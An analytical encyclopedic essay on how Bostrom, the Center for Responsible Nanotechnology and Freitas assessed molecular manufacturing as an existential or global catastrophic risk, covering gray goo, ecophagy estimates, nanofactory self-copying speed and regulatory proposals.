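# Molecular nanotechnology in early existential-risk writing: Bostrom, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and Global Catastrophic Risks

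## Molecular manufacturing and the writers who treated it as a global risk

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things with computer-controlled nanoscale machines, which would guide chemical reactions so that atoms and small molecules bond in chosen places. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. People who took the idea seriously expected such machines to make very strong materials, tiny computers, medical devices and more machines like themselves, cheaply and from common raw materials.

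Between 2001 and 2008, a small group of writers argued that molecular manufacturing could end civilization or permanently cripple it. The main figures were the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the two founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder. They had three routes to disaster in mind: small self-copying machines loose in the environment, factories that can build more factories, and the arms races or dictatorships that such factories might make possible.

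### What separates it from ordinary nanotechnology

In their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Phoenix and Treder used the term "nanoscale technologies" for all nanotechnology other than molecular manufacturing, which covers most of what is called nanotechnology. Sunscreen makers, for instance, mix in particles that block ultraviolet light, and chip makers can grow a carbon nanotube on a chip. In both cases a large machine makes a tiny and rather simple thing, and ordinary manufacturing has to finish the product. Large machines have trouble sending detailed instructions down to the nanometre scale, so their output is usually repetitive, partly random or copied from a template. Computer chips are an exception, since they are intricate at very small scales, but manufacturers need "masks" to pattern them, which are slow and extremely expensive to produce.

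The chapter's test for molecular manufacturing is whether "a general-purpose machine can build its physical duplicate and variants thereon". A chip plant fails because it cannot make another chip plant. A bacterium copies itself but is hardly general-purpose, since it cannot build a laptop from a blueprint. If a machine met both conditions, it could make more factories as easily as other products, so the supply of factories would no longer limit production. The machine could also build variants of itself, so engineers could use each generation to build a better one. Phoenix and Treder therefore expected progress beyond this point to be fast.

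The same test applies to the risks. Phoenix and Treder thought that some nanoparticles might prove quite toxic and that all of them needed study, but they considered this a familiar kind of industrial hazard. They wrote that better laboratory tools could help someone make a weaponized pathogen but would also help defenders. They thought faster computers might let a state track its people's every movement, but they expected powerful computers to arrive with or without nanotechnology. They concluded that none of the nanoscale technologies then in use or development seemed likely to present a global catastrophic risk. This concession seems sensible, but it means that their case depends entirely on molecular manufacturing, which nobody had built.

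### Feynman, Drexler and the move to fixed factories

Accounts of molecular manufacturing usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at Caltech on 29 December 1959. He described "manipulating and controlling things on a small scale" as a field where people had done little but could in principle do an enormous amount. Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* printed the talk two months later as Feynman (1960), *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*.

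K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the suggestion into a programme. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular manufacturing, its promise and its dangers, including self-copying machines that escape control. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, made the technical argument from established physics and chemistry, and Phoenix and Treder treated it as the field's foundational textbook. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote the technology and prepare for it. Much of the later writing on risk came from people who met through the institute or worked from Drexler's books.

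Drexler's picture of the machinery changed over time. In *Engines of Creation*, semi-autonomous devices called "assemblers" cooperate to build a product. In later designs, the devices that place the atoms, now called "fabricators", are fixed inside a nanofactory, a self-contained machine, perhaps the size of a tabletop, that joins their output into large products. In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Its message, as Drexler (2004) summarized it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture products. A nanofactory could still produce another nanofactory, but only if someone supplied the blueprint, energy and raw material.

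### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

How bad would a disaster have to be to count? Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, answered with a grid. One side of it is scope, meaning the size of the group at risk. The other is intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would fare. An "endurable" harm is one that people can recover from or find ways of living with. A "terminal" harm kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly. Bostrom's own examples fill five of the six cells:

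| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's subject is the sixth cell, existential risk. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so extinction is sufficient but not necessary. The dictatorship route counts only because of the second half of this definition, and the curtailment must be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be a horror but still endurable in Bostrom's sense, because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that froze human development for good would belong in the sixth cell.

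The third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom meant the best subjective estimate available at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test. Some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, given what people knew then. By the same reasoning, molecular manufacturing could have been an existential risk in 2002 even if it turns out to be impossible. This is a defensible way to talk about decisions under uncertainty, but it means that calling something an existential risk doesn't reveal much about whether it can happen.

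The 2008 book used a broader and looser category. Bostrom and Cirkovic defined a global catastrophic risk as one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". An event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage doesn't qualify, but one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses does, even if some region escapes unharmed. The editors deliberately left the definition vague between those points. They also added a column to the grid for "imperceptible" harms, such as the loss of one hair, and a "trans-generational" row to separate disasters that affect all future generations from those that mainly affect people now alive. Global catastrophic risks occupy the four cells at the severe corner of the grid, and existential risks are an especially severe subset of them.

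The two standards differ greatly in practice. The Black Death, both world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 all meet the wider one, and humanity recovered from each. A war fought with nanofactory-built weapons could be a global catastrophe by the editors' numbers without coming close to Bostrom's sixth cell, so an argument that meets the 2008 standard may not meet the 2002 one. Phoenix and Treder used the wider standard, so their chapter also covers problems such as mass unemployment and crime, which they thought catastrophic only in extreme versions.

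### From a talk in Palo Alto to CRN

Bostrom first presented his material in April 2001, in a special-interest session at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, California. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited comments on the written paper, which he called a "beefed-up version" of the talk. He wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper and said it paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in 2002. Bostrom listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of likelihood, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war below it. He offered the ordering more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

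The acknowledgments in that paper show how small this circle was. The people Bostrom thanked for comments included Treder, who had not yet founded CRN; Mark Gubrud, whose work on nanotechnology and international security was the source of the paper's arms-race argument; Robert Freitas, who had estimated how fast self-copying machines could consume the biosphere; and Milan Cirkovic, who later became Bostrom's co-editor.

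Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. Treder had managed technology and communications companies. Phoenix was an inventor and entrepreneur who had published on nanomedicine and nanoscale manufacturing. CRN's founding announcement (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003) envisioned a world that uses nanotechnology widely for good purposes and limits malicious uses through "effective administration of the technology". Phoenix described CRN's role as mainly educational. By 2007 its homepage, *Nanotechnology Research*, gave a fuller mission: to raise awareness of benefits and dangers, to speed up a thorough study of the military, economic, environmental, ethical and other implications, and to help create and carry out plans for responsible use worldwide.

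CRN was a very small organization for such large aims. It had its headquarters in New York, was affiliated with a charity called World Care, and had no paid positions. It was funded by small grants and individual donations. Howard (2005), who ran a weblog about nanotechnology, introduced it as "two guys" with an impact out of proportion to their number. They published a daily weblog from January 2004, and in October of that year the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2004) opened Wise-Nano, a site modeled on Wikipedia where anyone could add to a shared study of the technology and its effects. They also took their case to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

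### Fast development, done responsibly

CRN's founders wanted molecular manufacturing to go ahead "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly". They explained their position in an e-mail interview, Cascio's *Revolution in a Box* (2006), whose interviewer disclosed that he belonged to CRN's task force. They placed themselves between "resignation", which meant giving up on managing the technology, and "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technology itself. They wanted speed because they thought the technology dangerous, and they argued that "the only realistic alternative to responsible development is irresponsible development".

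By "responsible" they meant five things:

- precautions against a new arms race
- no monopoly for any one nation, bloc or corporation
- wide sharing of the benefits
- sensible global rules to protect the environment
- measures against severe economic disruption and the suffering it would bring

CRN's founders also responded to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about harm is itself a reason for caution. They distinguished two forms of it. They rejected the strict form, which requires inaction whenever an action might pose a risk, because it leaves out the risks of doing nothing. The active form requires people to look for the least risky realistic option and take responsibility for the risks that remain. The founders accepted this form and believed it favoured managed development.

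All of this assumes that someone will develop the technology sooner or later. Treder had said so in an April 2003 release from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), arguing that hoping the technology will go away is no plan. If he was right, the best available outcome may well be that a careful developer gets there first. If the technology is much harder than CRN thought, or if hardly anyone is trying to build it, a campaign for rapid development could help to create the danger it was supposed to manage. The founders' own account of the field gives the assumption somewhat mixed support. They told Cascio that technical progress was accelerating and the need for policy was more urgent than ever, but in the same interview they said that only a few companies were explicitly working on molecular manufacturing. They added that many more were doing relevant work without aiming at that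 goal, or without admitting to it.

### The task force, the book and the end of Treder's tenure

In August 2005 CRN announced a task force to study the technology's implications. Its charter members included Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the science-fiction author David Brin, according to *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Bostrom then chaired IEET, a think tank, and Treder was a fellow there. The task force soon had more than sixty members. The first eleven essays came out in March 2006 in *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, a peer-reviewed journal based in Basel, and the announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), said a second set would follow in the next issue. Freitas asked whether molecular manufacturing was "too dangerous to allow", Treder wrote about weapons, and Phoenix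 wrote about the need for limits. Other contributors covered policing, open-source economics, human enhancement and artificial intelligence. Treder said the purpose was to define the problems before proposing solutions.

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Phoenix and Treder's chapter, "Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk", is in the part on hostile acts, between chapters on biotechnology and totalitarianism. The placement fits its argument, which is mostly about how people would deliberately use nanofactories. A conference on the same theme met in Oxford that July. In the abstract of their talk there, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix said that the dangers might require some form of international regulation, and that a major unknown was how long the technology would take to arrive.

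Bostrom's paper, CRN's output and the 2008 chapter are less independent of one another than they appear. Treder commented on Bostrom's paper, Bostrom joined Treder's task force, and Bostrom then co-edited the book that included Treder's chapter. Their agreement that molecular manufacturing ranked among the gravest risks is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

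CRN lost its full-time director, Treder, soon after the book came out. He had led it for six years, according to IEET's *Opening Remarks* (2010). In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes (2011) describes persuading him to become IEET's managing director, a post Treder gave up in December 2011 after three years. Both lengths of service place his move at around the end of 2008. CRN still existed in early 2010, with Treder on its board of advisors.

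## Self-replicating machines released by intent or accident

The oldest of the three routes to disaster begins with a replicator, a small free-ranging machine that copies itself from materials in the environment. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario that became known as gray goo. He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start it. Bostrom worried about the same machines, but mainly that people might release them on purpose.

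### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom assumed that mature molecular manufacturing will let people build bacterium-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and copy themselves. Such robots could eat the biosphere or destroy it by poisoning it, burning it or blocking out sunlight.

Bostrom's next premise is that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, which would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet. There would therefore probably be a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence. During that time governments would have to keep the technology from people who would misuse it, which Bostrom expected to be hard. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes or large, recognizable plants, but replicators would require neither. One malicious person with the technology might then be enough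 to cause human extinction.

This scenario helps explain why Bostrom tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, though that category also includes arms races between states. He ranked accidental gray goo sixth, behind nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. He didn't give separate probabilities for these risks.

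Bostrom ranked accidents lower because engineers could prevent them in several ways. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. But he doubted that militaries would keep these precautions. He pointed out that states could in principle have limited nuclear technology to peaceful reactors, but they built weapons and put them on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war possible. A state might even make its own systems risky on purpose to make a threat more convincing.

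### How likely is "sooner or later"?

Bostrom predicted that once the technology had spread to rogue nations, hate groups and perhaps lone psychopaths, somebody would release a destructive replicator "sooner or later". He didn't put numbers on this, but a simple formula shows the reasoning. If n people or groups hold the technology, and each independently has a chance p of releasing a replicator during some period, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance for each holder, this is about 63% for 1,000 holders and over 99% for 5,000.

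The result depends heavily on the assumption that the holders' risks are independent. All the holders might face the same unknown, such as whether a replicator can survive outdoors. If the true figure is equally likely to be zero for every holder or 0.2% for every holder, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 43%.

"Sooner or later" also assumes that the danger persists. If better policing or new defences reduce the yearly risk, p, quickly enough, the cumulative risk may never come close to certainty. Finally, the argument assumes that the first release succeeds. Bostrom's scenario goes straight from the release of a replicator to the destruction of the biosphere, so it depends on how well the machine would work and what defenders could do about it.

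### Factories without replicators

As Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", nanofactories can multiply productive capacity without any free-ranging replicators. Bostrom's first premise would be easier to accept if industry did need them, because companies would then do much of an attacker's design work.

The Institute of Physics, which published their paper, explained in the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) why such a factory would not behave like a replicator. A robot arm pulled out of it would be inert. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need a supply of purified raw materials. Developers wouldn't produce anything like a replicator while working towards the factory either, since the early machines would be tools that couldn't operate by themselves. Drexler accepted that physical law doesn't forbid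 a runaway replicator, but concluded that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering it would require.

How difficult would it be? CRN listed five capabilities that somebody would have to fit into one very small package, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote at length:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell, to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
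- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them
- metabolism, to break down whatever the machine finds into simple feedstock
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into new machinery

Work on nanofactories would provide the fabrication capability, but the other four would still need substantial engineering. Metabolism looks especially hard, because a nanofactory runs on a purified chemical, while a replicator would have to use leaves, soil or whatever else was around it.

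Phoenix and Treder took the same position in their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. They saw no risk that the development or use of molecular manufacturing would create replicators by accident "at any point". They also thought replicators had no apparent commercial value, no significant military value and only limited value to terrorists, since weapons that don't replicate would be less cumbersome and more effective for most purposes. However, they said irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects or blackmailers might attempt a deliberate release, and they knew of no theoretical reason why it couldn't be done.

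This seems right about manufacturing, but it does less to rule out accidents in general, because anyone who deliberately builds a replicator can lose control of it. Bostrom's comparison with nuclear weapons concerns accidents of this kind. If the chapter is correct that replicators have little military value, there should at least be few programmes to build them.

The risk from hobbyists is harder to dismiss. CRN compared them to people who release computer viruses, often with little to gain. Freitas and Merkle cited the journalist Clive Thompson, who found that skilled virus writers often publish their code without releasing the virus, and that less skilled people then copy the code and release it. The same could happen with replicator designs. The engineering difficulty that Drexler and Phoenix described protects against replicators only until somebody produces a working design. After that,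 a person with an unrestricted nanofactory might need only the file. The number of people who could build a replicator might therefore stay at zero for a long time and then become very large.

### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to quantify ecophagy, the consumption of the biosphere by replicators. He was then a research scientist at the Texas company Zyvex.

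He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing else slowed them down, one such machine and its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

In practice, several things would slow it down. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth from one release site. An attacker could cut this to about six hours by using 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Raw materials could also run short. The early designs that Freitas examined needed a lot of sulfur relative to how much occurs in nature, and waiting for it might slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

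Waste heat is harder for an attacker to avoid. Freitas assumed that making each kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules. To keep warming of the Earth below about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, the replicators would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would release heat more quickly, so monitors would notice them sooner.

An attacker would need the 20 months only to stay inconspicuous, and a less cautious one could go faster. By Freitas's figures, replicators that heated the Earth's surface almost to the boiling point of water could complete their last doubling, which consumes half the biosphere, in about two weeks. The time also depends on how much heat is assumed to be released. If each kilogram released only 0.1 megajoules, the last doubling might take as little as 1,000 seconds, although Freitas knew of no design that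 could achieve this. Very slow replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year just to outpace natural regrowth.

Freitas also considered replicators that would first multiply away from living things, on the sea floor, on bare rock or in the air. The airborne kind would run on sunlight and take carbon from the atmosphere. In the worst case, airborne replicators spread evenly around the world from the start could block out the sun in about two days. Instruments could already detect 1% dimming in 2000, but the sunlight would dim that much only three and a half hours before full darkness.

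As a defence, Freitas proposed a fleet of non-replicating robots carrying microscopic nets, with 88 kilograms of robots stationed at each of a million sites. They would need about 24 hours to sweep the whole atmosphere once. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their full number, but at the assumed speed of copying this would give only about 14 hours' warning. Freitas noted that growth would slow sharply once the replicators had blocked their own sunlight, so defenders could still catch up, though the sky would already be dark.

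A malicious designer could make defence harder still by having the replicators multiply quietly and then switch to pure destruction. Freitas thought defenders would have some advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. Defenders could build and position their machines beforehand, those machines wouldn't have to copy themselves while fighting, and disabling a complex machine generally takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction began, only the advance preparation would remain fully effective. He therefore wanted very thorough surveillance. Checking every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would take roughly 10²¹ monitoring robots, which would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts.

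Freitas concluded that every scenario he had examined seemed to allow early detection and an effective response. His calculations support this if the monitors and defensive robots have already been built, but they are compatible with Bostrom's period of vulnerability before then.

### Could a fixed number of robots clean up an outbreak?

Phoenix and Treder thought that cleaning up an outbreak would probably be impossible with the technology of 2008, and difficult or perhaps impossible even with molecular manufacturing. Defenders might heat or irradiate the area, seal it off, or spread a chemical that clogs the replicators' intakes. The chapter's most hopeful suggestion was to use cleanup robots. Drawing on Freitas's work, Phoenix and Treder argued that the robots could fight an exponentially growing population of replicators without multiplying exponentially themselves.

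Their reasoning is that a cleanup robot spends most of its time searching, and that it finds replicators faster where there are more of them. Let R be the number of replicators, g their growth rate and C the number of cleanup robots. If each robot finds and disables kR replicators per unit of time, where k measures how good it is at searching, then

dR/dt = (g − kC)R

Growth and removal are both proportional to R, so the size of the outbreak doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. The replicators decline exponentially if kC is greater than g, but if kC is less than g they keep growing exponentially, though more slowly than they would without removal. A fixed fleet is therefore enough only if it contains more than g/k robots. That could be a very large number for fast-copying machines hidden in soil or seawater, where searching is slow.

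The equation also assumes that finding a replicator takes much longer than disabling it. In a dense outbreak this stops being true, because the next replicator is always close by. If each one takes a time h to disable, no robot can remove more than 1/h of them per unit of time, however many there are. The requirement then becomes

C > g/k + ghR

The first term is fixed, but the second grows with the outbreak. In a similar condition in Freitas's paper, the defenders' mass must be at least the replicators' mass multiplied by the time it takes to find and destroy one replicator and divided by the time one takes to copy itself. If copying takes 1,000 seconds and disabling takes 10, a dense outbreak requires about one cleanup robot for every hundred replicators. The chapter's claim is therefore correct for a thin infestation and a large enough fleet, but the same fleet could lose if it arrived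 late.

### Force, timing and regulation

Bostrom's most drastic recommendation was that states should be ready to use preemptive force as a last resort. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a device that can make a wide range of structures to atomic precision. People can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence. Replicator designs may be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public.

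Bostrom argued that the only option in that situation is to stop the technology from spreading until defences are in place. He hoped most nations would accept temporary limits and monitoring. Those that refused would face persuasion, then pressure and finally force, even if they had done nothing violent. He opposed waiting for a demonstration of the danger "because it might itself be the end". He wrote that the force should be no greater than necessary and that compensation for the country's people might be appropriate.

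The argument is fairly strong if all its premises are granted. But the premise that the technology is hard to police also limits what force can achieve. A coalition can threaten a government that openly refuses to sign, but it may never find a hidden laboratory or a lone psychopath. In the earlier example, cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 100 reduces the chance of a release from about 63% to about 10%. That reduction would be well worth having, but only if defences arrived before the technology spread again. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would also risk nuclear holocaust, the second item on Bostrom's list.

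A government deciding whether to strike pre-emptively would also have to trust a forecast about machines that nobody had yet built. Bostrom stipulated that people could predict the advantage of attack over defence, but Phoenix and Treder, writing about war more broadly, called that balance one of the biggest unanswered questions. They also warned that a mistaken but widely accepted argument for instability could lead to needless and destructive pre-emption. Their warning was about arms races, but it seems to apply equally well here.

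Bostrom's broader recommendation, which doesn't depend on force, was differential technological development. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He recommended it because no ban on a commercially valuable technology is likely to be fully effective, and with replicators a single violation could be fatal, but people may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive capabilities.

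Bostrom preferred superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, to come before advanced nanotechnology because it would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the period of vulnerability, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, which matters if that is a better path to superintelligence than artificial intelligence. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the causes of sudden extinction, but he thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually. His argument also holds only if faster progress helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which he didn't show.

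Freitas and Merkle likewise thought that a general ban would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who might build defences. They favoured banning only the most dangerous systems, together with monitoring and defences positioned in advance. Freitas had already proposed an immediate international moratorium on autonomous foraging replicators made from nonbiological hardware, along with satellite surveillance for unexplained hot spots. Phoenix and Drexler agreed that authorities should prohibit dangerous replicators. The computer scientist Bill Joy, a prominent critic of nanotechnology, objected that a global defensive shield would itself be "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. There is some basis for this worry, since Freitas's plan would put vast numbers of robots into the air, the soil and perhaps living cells.

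British scientific institutions saw much less urgency. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop as part of a joint study of nanotechnology. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The study's final report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future and directed regulators to more pressing issues.

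## The self-copying nanofactory: design, feasibility and forecasts

The second route to disaster requires only that a nanofactory can build another one quickly, even though it couldn't escape and consume the biosphere as a replicator might. A country or group with one factory could then soon own millions. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003), published in the same journal as Bostrom's paper, is one of the few detailed attempts to estimate how quickly a nanofactory could copy itself.

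### How the factory would work

A single fabricator is too slow to make anything large. Phoenix calculated that even at a million atoms a second, it would need more than a billion years to build one gram of product. He proposed running enormous numbers of fabricators at once and joining their products.

It also helps to make the fabricators tiny, as Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, explained. If a tool shrinks to a tenth of its length, its mass falls by a factor of 1,000 and it can move about ten times as fast. The time it needs to process its own mass is therefore proportional to the fourth power of its length. A two-kilogram microscope that places ten carbon atoms a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to place its own mass. The same tool shrunk a millionfold, to 100 nanometres, would need about ten seconds. (Phoenix gave 100 seconds, because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

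In the 2003 design, each fabricator is about 200 nanometres wide. In every production cycle it builds one block of its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Small cranes join eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, larger cranes join eight of those cubes, and so on. After 19 rounds the cube is 10.5 centimetres wide and contains 8¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, of the original blocks. The blocks lock together through ridges on their faces, so joining them involves no chemistry. A designer could also fold a product inside the cube and unfold it afterwards, so that a factory could make things larger than itself.

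With so many parts, some will always be broken. Phoenix assumed that background radiation would disable about 0.024% of the fabricators each year, which is enough to spoil some ten billion blocks in a three-hour cycle. His remedy was to install nine units wherever the factory needs eight. If each unit fails with a small probability q, the group fails only when at least two of the nine do. There are 36 possible pairs, so the probability is about

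36q²

With q = 0.00024, one level of spares reduces the yearly chance of failure to about two in a million, a second to less than two in ten billion, and a third to about one in 10¹⁸. The factory has about 3 × 10¹⁴ groups at the third level, so the chance that any of them fails in a year is roughly 0.03%. Phoenix added a fourth level as a safety margin. Each production module therefore has 8,192 working fabricators and 4,930 spares. A module is a few thousandths of a centimetre across and has its own computer.

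The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Phoenix acknowledged that one radioactive particle might destroy several neighbouring fabricators, in which case engineers would have to place the spares farther apart.

### How fast could it copy itself?

The tabletop version would measure about 94 × 92 × 41 centimetres, weigh 9.4 kilograms and make about 4 kilograms of diamond-like product every three hours. Phoenix estimated its energy use by adding up rough figures for losses from friction, chemistry and computing, then rounding up generously. The result was about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so a factory at full speed would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat.

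In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder put the nanofactory's energy use at about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, citing a 2005 study by Phoenix, and call this comparable to refining aluminium. The comparison understates the nanofactory's relative energy use, since aluminium smelters use only about 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram.

The speed of copying depends mostly on the three-hour cycle, which is one of the weaker numbers in the paper. Ralph Merkle had calculated that a self-contained fabricator he designed could place a billion atoms in 28 hours. Phoenix assumed that a similar mechanism could run about ten times faster with a better control system. He called the resulting estimate "plausible, though not defensible".

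A factory weighs more than twice what it makes in one cycle, so it would need two or three cycles to produce its own mass. Phoenix added another cycle to replace blocks damaged by radiation, for a total of three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. He gave fifteen hours elsewhere in the paper, and the summary by Freitas and Merkle gives twelve. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the cycle itself.

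The first factory would take longer, because engineers would have to work up from a single fabricator through about 60 devices, each roughly twice as large as the last. Phoenix put the minimum at about 40 days if every design worked the first time. He expected debugging to add time, but thought engineers could design and simulate most of the factory before the first fabricator existed. The world might then have little time to adjust between the first fabricator and the arrival of products in large numbers.

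In September 2004 an engineer blogging as selenite0 accepted that the basic design could probably work but disputed its speed. He argued that a new factory would be useless without a 200-kilowatt power supply and a large cooling plant, so those would have to be copied too. He also calculated that moving and joining the blocks would take 23 minutes, compared with Phoenix's estimate of a few seconds. He doubted that simulations could reveal the "unknown unknowns" that cause the worst problems in new technologies. He expected the first self-copying system to be a slow proof of concept that couldn't compete with specialized factories.

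Phoenix replied that solar collectors could supply the power and thin solid-state coolers could remove the heat, though he admitted he hadn't calculated the mass of the cooling plant. He argued that designers could allow for uncertainty by building in extra capacity. He also thought that automating the last 1% of the process would cut costs at least a thousandfold.

The 23 minutes matter little compared with a three-hour cycle. The objection about supporting equipment is much stronger, and the 2008 chapter gives separate estimates for copying a factory alone ("days or perhaps even hours") and for copying it with everything it needs. But slower copying mostly delays the outcome. If the whole system doubled only once a month, one factory could still become a billion in two and a half years.

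### Doubling and the limits of energy

If the number of factories doubled every three days, one factory would become 1,024 after 30 days and about a billion after 90. Phoenix used a faster example in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), an interview for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He imagined a factory that copies itself in a day, producing a billion factories in a month.

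A billion factories running at 200 kilowatts each would need 200 terawatts, roughly ten times the rate at which humanity uses energy, so most of them would have to stand idle or run slowly. Building them would take less energy, but still a great deal. By Phoenix's figure of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, including cooling, an 8-kilogram factory would take about 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make. Going from half a billion factories to a billion in three days would therefore require about 14 terawatts, even if the factories made nothing else.

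In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder answered that nanofactories could probably build solar collectors and plants to make their own feedstock. The main limits would then be sunlight and light elements such as carbon. They thought a factory and all its supporting infrastructure might double in as little as a few days, but called this speculation because there were no detailed designs.

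Phoenix had estimated in 2003 that a lightweight collector could gather as much energy in a few days as was used to make it. If this takes T days, and all the energy goes into building more collectors, the power supply doubles about every 0.7T days. For it to double in three days, T would have to be about four, and no energy would be left for building factories.

The area needed for collectors is a further limit. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, 200 terawatts would take 5 million square kilometres of collectors, more than half the area of the Sahara. Phoenix's more optimistic assumptions give about 100 watts per square metre, or about 2 million square kilometres. Nobody could build collectors on that scale unnoticed. Phoenix and Treder also warned that so many collectors, or the waste heat from billions of factories, might disturb the climate.

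Energy needs therefore make the largest numbers unrealistic, at least within months, but they do much less to prevent the earlier growth that would matter in a conflict. The example reaches a million factories in 60 days. These would need 200 gigawatts, which the largest national grids could supply, and could make about 32,000 tonnes of products a day.

### The missing fabricator

All these numbers depend on a fabricator that nobody has built. Phoenix did not specify it, but assumed that it could make a variety of products as large and complex as itself, under digital control and from simple dissolved chemicals. He argued that a factory should follow quickly once a fabricator exists, and made no claim about how hard the fabricator would be to develop.

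The nanofactory would also have to be extremely reliable. Merkle's fabricator cannot detect its own mistakes, and a single error in its casing of 25 million atoms could let in contaminants that ruin the work. Phoenix concluded that the error rate would have to be below one in 25 million operations, and probably closer to one in a billion.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine placing one atom would have to control all the atoms around it, which would take many tiny "fingers". These would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and argued that machines could guide reactions by holding molecules in position, much as enzymes do. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need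 water, which limits what they can make, and that Drexler hadn't shown what chemistry would work without it.

Neither the exchange nor official reviews settled the matter. The US National Research Council examined the question in 2006 at Congress's request, and Phoenix gave its committee an early version of his 2005 paper. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Open Philanthropy's June 2015 review, the committee identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations. But it thought nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended experiments.

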